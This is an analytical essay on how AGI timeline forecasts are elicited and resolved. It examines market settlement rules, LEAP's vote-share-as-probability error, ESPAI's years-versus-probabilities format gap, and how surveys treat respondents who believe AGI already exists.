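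This kind of rule is easy to apply, because almost anyone can check whether a press release contains a certain sentence. But the forecaster must also predict the company's behaviour, not just its technology. A company may announce AGI early to attract investors, or avoid the word because of the consequences of using it. For example, under the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, some payments between them depended on whether AGI had arrived, and an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration by OpenAI. A market could use such a panel's verdict to settle the question, which would remove some of the company's discretion but delay settlement until the panel decided.

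Companies have so far been reluctant to claim that they have developed AGI. In October 2025 the Metaculus community gave a 1% chance that a major AI lab would make that claim by the end of the year. An earlier question, on whether OpenAI would call GPT-5 AGI within 30 days of releasing it, resolved as "no". Neither the forecast nor the resolution is much evidence of how capable the systems were.

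The people who decide on an announcement, and their colleagues, know about it first. Drew, in *When Will We Reach AGI*, suggests that AI bets may hold clues to what close followers of the field expect, but also describes companies trying urgently to stop employees from betting on confidential information. Some inside knowledge might make the market price a more accurate forecast of the announcement, but not necessarily of the technology.

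The market for all companies also shows why prices for successive deadlines make a poor timeline distribution. Subtracting each price from the next gives a 7% chance of an announcement during 2029 and a 2% chance during 2030. If no company had announced AGI by the start of 2029, the chance of an announcement that year would be 7 out of the remaining 36, or 19%. The same calculation for 2030 gives 2 out of 29, or 7%. There is no obvious reason to expect companies to become so much less likely to announce AGI as the technology improves. More likely, few traders want to tie up their money for four years to correct a price that is off by a few cents.

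### Later agreement among people

A third approach is to have people judge, after the date has passed, whether the event happened. This suits events too broad for a list of tests, and nobody has to guess in 2026 which tests will still seem sensible in 2040. But it leaves today's disagreement over the definition for the future judges to deal with.

The Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* combined this approach with the Metaculus conditions. It would pay out if, in retrospect, a system had met them and "industry experts" agreed. One trader bet against it because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system. Another wanted to bet but rejected the rule because they thought industry experts were biased, and asked for a definition that could be tested scientifically. The rule also left out which experts would decide and how many had to agree.

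In autumn 2023, Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in the United States, asked experts whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. The question therefore required scientists to agree that AGI existed, not only that it be built. Of the 231 who answered, 45% thought this somewhat or very likely, 49% thought it somewhat or very unlikely, and 6% didn't know. The centre introduced the results as relevant to whether reliable AGI could be developed and in wide use around the world by 2040. That is a different question, because scientists could agree that AGI exists when only one laboratory has it, or disagree for years about whether a widely used system is AGI.

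A respondent might give AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2040 and, if it does, a 60% chance that scientists will agree by then that it has. Her chance of consensus by 2040 is 70% of 60%, or 42%, so she should answer "somewhat unlikely" even though she expects AGI by that date. There is good reason to expect scientists to disagree, since the researchers in the Cybernews survey were split on whether AGI already existed even though they had the same definition. The centre didn't ask for written explanations, so nobody can tell how many of the 49% doubted that AGI would arrive and how many doubted that scientists would agree it had.

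### The vote-share error in LEAP

LEAP used agreement as the rule for settling a question about the general pace of AI progress. Its first survey, in 2025, described what AI might be like at the end of 2030 under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and develops cures for cancer.

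No single test could settle which scenario had come true, because each contains many separate claims, and some may come true without the others. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The panel's vote would settle the question, and the institute could reward the forecasters whose predictions came closest to the result.

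On average, the experts predicted that 23% of panelists would choose rapid progress and 28% slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate. In its report and its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute restated these vote shares as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

Two panelists, Carla and Dev, can both answer 23% for different reasons. Carla is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to be so impressed by AI that they vote for "rapid" anyway. Dev thinks the outcome will be obvious to everyone, so either the whole panel will vote for "rapid" or nobody will. He gives rapid progress a 23% chance, which makes his expected vote share 23%. The survey records the same answer for both, even though Carla's probability of rapid progress is zero and Dev's is 23%.

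Recovering a probability from a vote share also requires knowing how the panelist expects people to vote in each case. The table lists some of the probabilities consistent with an answer of 23%, if that answer is the panelist's average expectation.

| Expected "rapid" vote if progress is rapid | Expected "rapid" vote if it isn't | Panelist's probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
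| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 5% | 40% |

In the second row, for instance, a 19% chance of an 80% vote and an 81% chance of a 10% vote give an average vote share of about 23%. The true probability can be well above or below the vote share, so no standard correction will convert one into the other.

The main public criticism came in November 2025 in another Effective Altruism Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Its writer compared the mistake to reading a forecast that Joe Biden would get 55% of the vote as a 55% chance that he would win. The writer also pointed out that someone 51% sure of a 30% vote share and someone 99% sure of it would both answer 30%.

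Another example in the discussion was the question of what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that an Icelandic volcano has erupted. The critic argued that a person who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 100%, and a person who thinks it is 49% likely should answer 0%. This is right if people name the most likely share. If they give the average of the shares they expect, as Dev did, they answer 51% and 49%, which matches the probabilities. The institute's scoring could push people towards either reading, since a penalty based on squared error rewards the average, while one based on the plain distance from the result rewards the median. But even with the right penalty, the expected vote share equals the probability only when everyone will agree on what happened. Volcanologists would agree about an eruption, but a panel choosing between three loosely described AI scenarios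 almost certainly would not agree on which one had happened.

One of the report's authors, who was not speaking officially for the institute, defended the presentation in the comments. The author said the question relied on "intersubjective resolution", which means scoring forecasts against other people's judgement, and cited earlier research on the method. The author conceded that some people find the method unintuitive, but said it made it possible to offer incentives for accurate answers. The author agreed to add that the figures referred to the scenario that best matched reality, and maintained that they could still be called probabilities. Offering incentives is a good reason to ask about votes, but it doesn't make a predicted vote share a probability. The added wording would not have helped, since Carla gives rapid progress no chance of being the best match either.

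The institute changed its wording by 2 December 2025, after the blogger titotal had also raised the issue with it. The report and forum announcement now state that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Titotal published a full explanation of the error a few days later. The survey data stayed the same, so the experts' own probabilities for the three scenarios remain unknown.

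The critic's first complaint was a separate one, which the correction did not address. Panelists had to choose one of three scenarios, and even the slowest assumed a good deal of progress, such as household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The Metaculus community didn't expect such robots until mid-2032. The critic feared that this option would raise people's expectations, and wanted one in which AI more or less stagnated. The report's author replied that "best matching" also covers progress slower than the slow scenario, and that some respondents thought that scenario had already come true. Both could be right about the range of opinion, but only a trial with different sets of scenarios would show how much the options affect the answers.

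The institute could have obtained real probabilities and kept the scoring by changing the question slightly to "What is the chance that more panelists will choose 'rapid progress' than either of the other scenarios?" The same vote in 2030 would settle it. Carla would answer 0% and Dev 23%.

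## Asking for years or asking for probabilities

A pollster can name a probability and ask by what year AGI will be that likely, or name a year and ask how likely AGI is by then. Someone with a settled forecast would describe the same probability curve either way, but the AI researchers who answer ESPAI put human-level AI about twice as far away when asked for probabilities as when asked for years.

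### ESPAI's two versions

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the questionnaire for that year's survey, contains both versions of the HLMI question, and the 2023 wording was nearly identical. In one version, respondents answer "How many years until you expect" a 10% probability of HLMI existing, then a 50% and a 90% probability. In the other, they answer "How likely is it that HLMI exists" in 10, 20 and 40 years. Both versions use the same definition of HLMI and the same assumption that science continues undisrupted.

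AI Impacts calls a question "fixed-probabilities" when the pollster sets the probabilities and asks for years, and "fixed-years" when the pollster sets the years and asks for probabilities. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave each version to a random half of the respondents. Nobody answered both, so the versions can be compared only between groups, not within one person's answers. Each version of the HLMI question got roughly 850 answers, enough that a big difference between the groups can't be due to chance.

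The questions about FAOL, single occupations and narrow tasks use 10, 20 and 50 years, but the HLMI question uses 10, 20 and 40. Grace and colleagues explain that the 40 was a mistake in an earlier round, and that they kept it so the rounds would remain comparable.

### The answers in 2023

AI Impacts has published a summary of what people typed in, before anyone fitted curves to it. The tables give the median answer to each question, followed in brackets by the range that covers the middle 70% of answers. People who were asked for years gave these:

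| Probability named | Years until HLMI | Years until FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 (2 to 20) | 40 (10 to 100) |
| 50% | 20 (7 to 50) | 70 (20 to 200) |
| 90% | 50 (15 to 100) | 100 (35 to 500) |

People who were asked for probabilities gave these:

| Date named | Probability of HLMI | Probability of FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | 10% (0% to 50%) | 0% (0% to 10%) |
| In 20 years | 30% (4% to 75%) | 2% (0% to 30%) |
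| In 40 years | 50% (10% to 95%) | not asked |
| In 50 years | not asked | 10% (0% to 60%) |

For HLMI, the median time to a 50% chance was 20 years in the group asked for years and 40 in the group asked for probabilities. The median time to a 10% chance was also twice as long in the second group, at 10 years rather than 5. Grace and colleagues found the same ratio after fitting and averaging curves, with 17 years (2040) for the first group and 34 years (2057) for the second, counting from 2023. The published date of 2047 comes from giving both groups equal weight.

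The two groups' answers can also be compared as probabilities for a given date. Linear interpolation between the medians of the group asked for years gives a 23% chance of HLMI within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 77% within 40. The group asked for probabilities gave medians of 10%, 30% and 50% for the same dates.

The formats are harder to compare for FAOL, because the median respondent asked for probabilities never gave one as high as 50%. The medians reached 10% at 40 years in the group asked for years and at 50 years in the group asked for probabilities, a much smaller difference than a doubling. At 50 years, the straight line through the medians of the group asked for years gives 23%, against the other group's 10%. The format therefore seems to matter here too, but the medians are mostly too far apart in time to measure by how much.

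Respondents disagree with each other by even more. Among people asked for years, the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance of HLMI ran from 7 to 50 years, a sevenfold range. But disagreement within a group widens the spread of answers without moving the group's median, which the format does move. Between 2022 and 2023, the combined HLMI date moved by 13 years, the biggest shift in the survey's history, and the 17-year difference between the formats is larger than that. The shift was real, since both rounds used both formats. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years implied by the combined 2022 forecast.

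Averages of the raw answers would be useless for this comparison. Answers in years, unlike percentages, have no upper limit, so a few enormous ones can dominate the mean. The mean time to a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, and the mean time to a 90% chance was about 457,000 years.

### Retail salespeople

The question about when machines could fully take over a retail salesperson's work allows a stricter test that needs no curve. If a person's 50% date is 2043 or earlier, her probability that it happens by 2043 must be at least 50%, and vice versa. Since AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, the share of people with a 50% date by 2043 should be about the same as the share who give a probability of at least 50% for 2043.

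Of those asked for years, 85% gave 2043 or earlier as the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. Of those asked for probabilities, a quarter gave AGI a 30% chance or less of arriving by 2043, so at most 75% could have given it a chance of 50% or more. The gap between the two groups is probably larger than ten points, because the median probability was exactly 50%.

The two formats also disagreed about later dates. Among people asked for probabilities, the median for 2073 was 90%, but 85% of the people asked for years put their 90% date well before 2073. More than a quarter of the people asked for probabilities gave 2073 a probability of 100%, so many in this group were confident, but fewer than the other group's answers would suggest.

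### Who else shows the effect

AI Impacts first noticed the pattern while preparing the 2016 survey. Its *Chance date bias* (2017) reports the effect among both AI experts and workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. All the questions were about AI. AI Impacts had not seen the effect elsewhere and called the evidence modest. The 2022 and 2023 surveys have since repeated the result with many more people.

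In *Things I believe about making surveys, after making some surveys*, Katja Grace guesses that the difference between asking for years and asking for probabilities extends at least to other events that seem unlikely. She adds that people give a different 10% date when asked for it alone than when also asked for the 50% and 90% dates. So the format matters even when every question asks for years, and a survey that asks only for a 50% date may get a different answer than ESPAI would.

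Question format complicates comparisons between surveys. The pre-2016 surveys that AI Impacts knew of asked for years, and their 50% dates for something like HLMI ranged from 2035 to 2050. To compare its results with theirs, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* uses 2057, the median among respondents asked for years, instead of the combined date of 2061. The survey at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security also asked for years, so some of the gap between its dates and ESPAI's may come from the format, as well as from differences in definition and respondents.

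### Possible causes

Nobody has established why the formats differ. Several explanations sound plausible, and the published answers allow a rough check on most of them.

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), by Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, reports five studies in which people assigned probabilities to a list of possible outcomes. Their answers leaned towards equal probabilities for every outcome on the list, so splitting one outcome into several raised its total probability. Fox and Clemen proposed that people start from equal probabilities and adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even experts in decision analysis showed it.

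To see how this could affect a question about AGI, suppose a respondent believes there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2035. One survey offers her three options: by 2035, from 2036 to 2050, and later or never. Dividing the probability equally among them would put 33% on AGI by 2035. Another survey splits the first option into five and keeps the other two, so an equal division would put five-sevenths, or 71%, on AGI by 2035. If her answers land halfway between an equal division and her real belief, she reports a 32% chance of AGI by 2035 in the first survey and 51% in the second.

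ESPAI's three dates divide the future into four parts: the next 10 years, the 10 after that, the 20 after that, and everything later. Giving each part an equal share would produce cumulative probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%. For HLMI, the answers from the group asked for years implied almost the same figures, 23%, 50% and 77%. If those are close to what researchers believe, a pull towards equal shares would barely have changed the answers of the group asked for probabilities, yet that group gave 10%, 30% and 50%. For FAOL, the pull would have raised the probabilities, but they were lower. Only the answers about retail salespeople fit, because most people expected that event early and a pull towards equal shares would have made it look later. The bias may well be present in ESPAI, but it can't be the main cause of the gap between the two groups.

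People who are unsure of a number tend to stay close to one they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. Respondents who are asked for probabilities see 10, 20 and 40 years, and may take these as a hint about when the event is likely, while those asked for years see no dates. The direction of any effect is hard to predict, because the dates may lead a respondent who expects HLMI in five years to answer later and one who expects it in a century to answer earlier. A trial could test for anchoring by offering some people 5, 10 and 20 years and others 20, 40 and 80. If both groups gave about the same probability for year 20, anchoring on the dates could be ruled out.

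Every HLMI median in the tables is a round number. People tend to round years to 10, 20, 50 or 100, but percentages to any multiple of ten. Someone whose 50% date is 34 years away might therefore write 20, 30 or 50. This adds noise, but it would produce a twofold difference in the time to 50% only if people rounded years down far more often than up, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

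Many people have trouble with small probabilities and may write 0% when they mean 2%. The median probability of FAOL within 10 years was exactly zero, which nobody who thinks the future is hard to predict can really mean. But this error lowers an answer by a few percentage points at most, so it can't turn a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years into 30%.

In the questions about occupations and tasks, people asked for years saw the labels "small chance", "even chance" and "high chance" beside the percentages, while people asked for probabilities saw no labels. Someone asked for years might name the date at which a "high chance" seems right without thinking hard about 90%. However, the HLMI question had no labels in either version, and answers to the two versions still differed by a factor of two.

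Respondents who are asked about 10, 20 and 40 years may misread the question and give the chance that HLMI arrives in each period, when the question asks for the chance that it has arrived by each date. Their later figures would then be too low, which fits the direction of the difference between the two question wordings. Grace and colleagues removed sets of answers in which the probability fell over time, but people who misread the question and happened to give rising figures would have stayed in. This explanation is worth testing, and a simple test would be to show respondents the total that their answers imply and ask whether they meant it.

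One possible explanation is that people asked "How many years until" take the event's arrival for granted, while people asked "How likely is it" think of reasons it might not happen. A doubtful respondent could answer both questions honestly and still give later dates to the second. This would fit the results for HLMI, FAOL and retail salespeople, as well as Grace's guess that the effect extends to events that seem unlikely. It seems the most promising of these explanations, though no experiment has tested it. If it is right, the difference should shrink when people are asked about an event they regard as certain but can't date, such as the next total solar eclipse visible from a given city.

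A commenter on Grace's post proposed a more formal account, in which people hold a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. Suppose a researcher finds two views of AI equally reasonable. HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years on the faster view, but only a 30% chance on the slower one, where the chance reaches 50% after 40 years. If asked when the chance reaches 50%, she gives the earlier date, 20 years. If asked how likely HLMI is within 20 years, she gives the lower probability, 30%, so both her answers match the medians in the tables.

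The account matches the numbers because the example was built to match them, and it doesn't explain why anyone would lean towards the faster view for one question and the slower view for the other. Another commenter thought the idea was useful but too precise. They described having many possible distributions and no way to weight them, and said any answer would fall somewhere in the middle, at a point that depended on the wording of the question "and probably what I ate for breakfast".

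### Menus of years

Some polls ask for a year but offer a list to choose from, so the pollster has to decide how to divide the future. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, asked by what year AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do. Voters were to give the median of their distribution by placing themselves at one of 21 positions:

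| Part of the scale | Positions offered |
|---|---|
| 2026 to 2030 | every year (5) |
| 2031 to 2050 | 2032, 2035, 2037, 2040, 2045, 2050 (6) |
| 2051 to 2100 | 2060, 2070, 2080, 2100 (4) |
| 2101 to 2300 | 2125, 2150, 2200, 2300 (4) |
| Beyond | "later" and "never" (2) |

The scale has as many positions for the years up to 2030 as for 2101 to 2300 and "later" combined. The middle position, the eleventh, is 2050, so a voter who had no idea and picked a position at random would be as likely to choose one before 2050 as one after it.

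One commenter, who saw no sound way to choose a median year, picked one at random. The last year listed was about 275 years away, so the commenter had a website draw a number from 1 to 275. The first draw was 133, which meant 2158, and the second was 58, which meant 2083. The midpoint of the range is 138 years, or 2163. Someone with no idea when AGI will arrive would therefore give a median of 2050 if they treated the poll's options as equally likely, and 2163 if they treated the years as equally likely. The 113-year difference comes entirely from how the pollster spaced the options.

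The voters were not completely ignorant, and their median was 2035, the seventh position on the scale. The poll's author estimated that a continuous scale would have given about 2034. That estimate corrects for rounding to the nearest listed year, which evidently matters little, but not for any pull from the range or the midpoint. Measuring that pull would require giving other voters a different set of years. A 2023 LessWrong survey, which the author used as a model for the question, had a median of 2030, but the respondents and survey dates differ too much for a comparison to isolate the effect of the scale.

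The poll's voting tool also didn't show the years, so people had to count positions and look them up in the list. One voter who meant 2029 appeared beside the label "70% 2026". The author asked people to write their year in a comment, which helps readers but doesn't correct a misplaced vote.

In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom describe their 2012–13 survey, which used a menu with equal steps. Respondents could pick any single year from 2012 to 5000, or tick "never". The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%, so the menu evidently didn't pull answers towards its midpoint, the year 3506. Respondents probably ignored most of the list as absurd. A menu that stops at 2100 or 2300 may influence people more because it looks more like a considered range.

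Müller and Bostrom asked for years, so their figures should be compared with those from the ESPAI respondents who were also asked for years. In 2023 the ESPAI figures were 5, 20 and 50 years, or 2028, 2043 and 2073. The two sets of dates are very close, although the surveys were about ten years apart and ESPAI's definition of HLMI is much more demanding.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The format of a probability question can affect the answers too. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey in which college graduates estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. The institute also asked for the answer as a "1 in X" chance, after giving examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median was then 1 in 15 million. Since 5% is 1 in 20, the two medians differ by a factor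 of 750,000.

The institute changed the form of the answer and the list of examples at once, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. Either could plausibly explain it. People who answer in percentages mostly think in whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1 in 100. Reading about lightning shows people that a real danger can be thousands of times less likely than that.

The post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* cites the extinction result as proof that wording can change answers enormously. One of the LEAP report's authors, again speaking personally, replied that this conflates two issues. In the author's view, the extinction result reflects the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities, while framing effects mainly concern a question's phrasing. The author added that the institute is testing within LEAP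 how sensitive the answers are to framing and to how it collects them. The post's writer answered that it takes at least two versions of a question to tell how much a wording biases the results.

The researcher is right that the size of the effect doesn't carry over to most timeline questions. Estimates of the chance of extinction have room to shrink by a factor of a million. The median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30%, or about 1 in 3, and it is hard to imagine a list of examples that would turn this into 1 in 2 million. But the writer's point about needing two versions holds at any probability, and nobody would have seen the difference between ESPAI's formats if AI Impacts had used only one.

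Small probabilities occur at the early end of timeline distributions. At least half of the people asked for the probability of FAOL within 10 years typed 0%. They may have meant 1 in 250 or 1 in 10 million, and an answer typed in a percentage box doesn't show which. The difference hardly affects the 50% date, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how seriously researchers take a very early arrival.

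In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts considers whether ESPAI respondents who give a 5% chance of extinction might really mean something far smaller. It argues that a person whose true estimate was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher figures than the rest, although they had presumably had more occasion to compare the risk with other unlikely events. The rounding argument is convincing if respondents already had an estimate in mind, but weaker if they had none until the percentage box suggested one. Katja Grace knows of only one observation of the "1 in X" effect, and notes that even if other researchers replicate it, the smaller answers need not be the better ones.

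### Which format is more accurate

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know which of ESPAI's formats is more accurate, and for AGI nobody can know yet. An accurate forecast could be one that matches what the respondent believes or what actually happens. It hasn't been established that HLMI has happened, so there is no date against which to score the two groups. Comparing answers with beliefs is no easier, because researchers can only learn a respondent's beliefs by asking more questions, which also have to use some format. AI Impacts mentions that purists might go further and call expert opinion on these matters undefined or unstable. If so, respondents have no exact views for either format to distort.

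Research on other subjects slightly favours naming the years and asking for probabilities. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (2008), Ali Abbas, David Budescu and colleagues had people describe their uncertainty about a quantity in both ways. The experimenters either fixed a probability and searched for the matching value, or fixed a value and searched for the matching probability, as ESPAI does when it names years. Fixing the value worked slightly but consistently better, including on accuracy and on whether the answers rose as they should. But the participants reached each answer through a series of comparisons with a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector whose size represents a probability. Typing three numbers into a web form is much cruder, so the small advantage may not carry over.

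Forecasts of narrower AI milestones weakly suggest the opposite. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) judged whether AI could already do each task in the first ESPAI. The experts' median forecasts implied that AI would have reached 9 milestones by then, and Levermore counted 10. Levermore also calculated the experts' Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if they had divided every wait by 1.5.

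The 2016 respondents who were asked for probabilities were given dates no earlier than 2026, so their answers could not yet be scored directly in 2023. Answers from the respondents who were asked for years could be, and making their predicted times 50% longer, which would have moved them toward the other group's answers, would have made them less accurate. This is mild evidence for asking for years, at least for tasks that AI was going to master soon.

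The ten-year date has now passed, so a researcher could score both groups on the same tasks with the same deadline. The result would still need careful interpretation because the tasks are not independent. Faster progress in AI brings most of them forward together, so the format that produces earlier dates then scores better on nearly all of them, even if it is not a better way to ask. A fair trial would need questions from many fields, including some where events came sooner than people expected and some where they came later.

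## Existing systems and the lower tail

"How many years until you expect" high-level machine intelligence is an awkward question for a researcher who thinks it already exists. She might enter zero, if the form accepts it, or the shortest time that seems credible, perhaps one year. She might also assume the question means something more advanced than today's AI and estimate when that will arrive, or she might leave the answer blank. The same belief can therefore produce four different responses, each with a different effect on the published results.

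ESPAI's other format, which asks how likely it is that HLMI will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years, works better for a respondent who thinks it already exists. She can answer 100% each time, because a machine that exists now will presumably still exist then. An analyst checking the answers for consistency still has to be careful to remove only people whose probabilities fall over time, since requiring probabilities to rise would exclude her.

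The problem was probably small for ESPAI in 2023. In the group that gave years, the middle 70% of answers for a 10% chance of HLMI started at two years, so at most 15% of that group can have entered a lower number. Skipping was also rare. AI Impacts reports that 95% of respondents reached the last question and that they answered nearly every question they saw.

Some people decline to take a survey because they reject its assumptions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the AI researcher Thomas Dietterich declined the AI Impacts survey after reading it, partly because some questions assumed that HLMI would be built. Someone who thinks AGI has already arrived could likewise object to the assumption that it hasn't, and would be counted only as a nonrespondent.

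Lists of scenarios can have the same gap. In 2025, some LEAP respondents thought the slowest scenario for the end of 2030 had already come true. To them, "slow progress" meant five years of no progress, and the list had no option for progress that was merely slow. A panelist who held this view and expected others to share it would have predicted few votes for "slow" even if she thought AI progress was about to slow sharply.

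### What Cybernews found

Cybernews offered "already exists" as an answer in its online survey of 1 to 9 October 2026. All the respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. The survey defined AGI as performing at the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The percentages below come from Playtech, and the numbers of people are calculated from those percentages and the total of 103 respondents.

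| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| AGI already exists | 22.3% | 23 |
| Within two years | 24.3% | 25 |
| In three to five years | 19.4% | 20 |
| It cannot be achieved | 3.9% | 4 |
| All other answers | 30.1% | 31 |

The last row combines people who gave later dates with any who said they didn't know. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the survey, gives a separate figure for "don't know". If all 31 had given that answer, the 23 who said AGI exists would make up 32% of those with an opinion. Probably far fewer than 31 did, since on a similar question about AI that improves itself, only about 15% of respondents were left for "more than 25 years" and "don't know" combined.

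With 103 respondents, the usual 95% confidence interval around the 22.3% runs from about 15% to 31%. That interval assumes the respondents were a random sample, and there is little reason to think they were. Neither news report explains how Cybernews found them or how many people ignored the invitation. Of the respondents, 43.7% were from Europe, 26.2% from Asia and 21.4% from North America, where several of the leading AI companies are based. People with a strong opinion about AGI may also have been more likely to reply, especially since the head of Nvidia had announced its arrival a month earlier. Playtech itself warns that the survey doesn't represent a consensus among scientists.

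Asked what it would take to reach AGI, 52.4% of respondents thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they were enough. The last group is 20 people, three fewer than the 23 who said that AGI already exists. If AGI exists, current methods must have been enough to build it, so at least three people gave inconsistent answers. They may have been careless, or they may have ticked "already exists" while being only slightly more convinced of it than not, in which case "might be enough" was a sensible answer to the other question.

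This kind of doubt makes the 22.3% hard to turn into a probability. Suppose each researcher chose the answer that contained their median date. The 23 who ticked "already exists" then put the probability that AGI exists at 50% or more, and the others put it below 50%. The average probability could be anywhere from 11%, if the 23 were all at 50% and everyone else was at zero, to 61%, if the 23 were certain and everyone else was just under 50%.

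### The same answers without the option

If Cybernews had not offered "already exists" as an answer, the 23 people who chose it would have had to pick another answer or skip the question. The table shows how the headline shares would change depending on what they did.

| What the 23 do | Share expecting AGI by two years from now | Share expecting it by five years from now |
|---|---|---|
| Tick "already exists" | 46.6% | 66.0% |
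| Tick the earliest date instead | 46.6% | 66.0% |
| Skip the question | 31.3% | 56.3% |
| Assume a stricter definition and answer "more than five years" | 24.3% | 43.7% |

The 46.6% is 48 of 103 people. If the 23 skip the question, or an analyst drops them and rescales the rest, 25 of the remaining 80 (31.3%) expect AGI within two years. The share who think AGI is impossible rises from 3.9% to 5%, although the number of people who think so stays the same.

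Dropping the 23 means assuming that they would otherwise have answered like the other 80. It seems more likely that people impressed enough to call today's systems AGI would also give early dates for a stricter standard. But they wouldn't all do that, and the bottom row shows the other extreme.

Dropping the 23 affects the middle of the group less. With all 103 people ordered from earliest to latest answer, and those who didn't know placed at the end, the middle person falls in the "three to five years" bracket. After the 23 are dropped, the middle person is still in that bracket but moves from near its start to about three-quarters of the way through. The person a tenth of the way along moves from "already exists" to "within two years".

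Omitting an option for "AGI already exists" would have made no practical difference in 1972, when hardly anyone could have claimed that a computer had human-level intelligence. By late 2026 it would have affected more than a fifth of Cybernews's respondents. The results of a survey that keeps its old questions for comparison can therefore drift as more people come to think that AGI exists, because the dates it records depend increasingly on how those people handle a question with no option that fits their view. If they skip it, the group that still answers becomes steadily more sceptical.

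### One person's chance that AGI exists

Someone may also think there is only some chance that AGI exists. Elena, another imaginary forecaster, puts it at 20%. If AGI is not here yet, she thinks it is equally likely to arrive in any year that begins without it, at a rate that gives a 50% chance within ten years. After *t* years, her cumulative probability is

0.20 + 0.80 × (1 − 2^(−*t*/10)).

Her median is the date at which this total reaches 0.50. The second part then has to contribute 0.30, so 1 − 2^(−*t*/10) must equal 0.30 ÷ 0.80, or 0.375, which happens after about 6.8 years. A person with the same view of future progress who gives the present no chance has a median of ten years, so her 20% for the present makes her median more than three years earlier.

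Her 10% quantile is harder to give. It should be the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of having arrived, but she already puts the probability at 20% today, so strictly that date is in the past. She can't say when it was without also estimating when AGI might have been built. If a form requires a number of years, her best answer is zero.

The next table keeps the ten-year median for the case in which AGI is not here, and changes only the chance that it is.

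| Chance that AGI exists now | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 years | 10 years | 33.2 years |
| 5% | 0.8 years | 9.3 years | 32.5 years |
| 10% | today | 8.5 years | 31.7 years |
| 20% | no future date | 6.8 years | 30 years |
| 40% | no future date | 2.6 years | 25.8 years |
| 50% | no future date | today | 23.2 years |

Even a 5% chance that an existing system already counts as AGI halves the time to the 10% quantile, but it moves the 90% quantile by less than a year. Asking about existing systems therefore matters most in surveys whose readers care mainly about the early dates. If the chance is 50%, the median is today, and a journalist could report that the forecaster expects AGI "now", even though she is evenly split on whether it already exists and sees a 10% chance that it is more than 23 years away.

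Elena's answers look different in ESPAI's two formats. If she gives years for 10%, 50% and 90%, she types 0, 7 and 30, and the zero stands out as unusual. If she gives probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years, she types 60%, 80% and 95%, and an analyst would have no reason to suspect that a third of the 60% was about the present. A straight line from zero today to 60% in ten years gives a 6% chance of AGI within one year, but Elena's figure is 25%. The gamma curves that Zhang and colleagues fitted to their survey also start from zero, so they can't represent a lump of probability at the present either.

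### Why someone might say 20%

Elena's 20% could reflect uncertainty about what the pollster means by AGI, what existing systems can do, or how long it takes people to recognise AGI once it exists. A ticked box would look the same in all three cases. The public claims of 2026 include examples of each.

Four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in a *Nature* comment that AGI has already arrived. Erika Johnson's account for the university describes AGI as AI that can reason, learn and solve problems at levels comparable to humans. Johnson connects the claim to the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in a 1950 paper. Someone who accepts that standard can reasonably tick "already exists". With the same opinion of today's AI, they could answer "not yet" to ESPAI, because its definition requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

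Other claims come with no definition. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them named a definition, a test or a threshold. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, responded to Huang by citing ten very different tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. Under their proposal, success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Huang and Marcus could agree about every test result and still give different answers when asked whether AGI has arrived.

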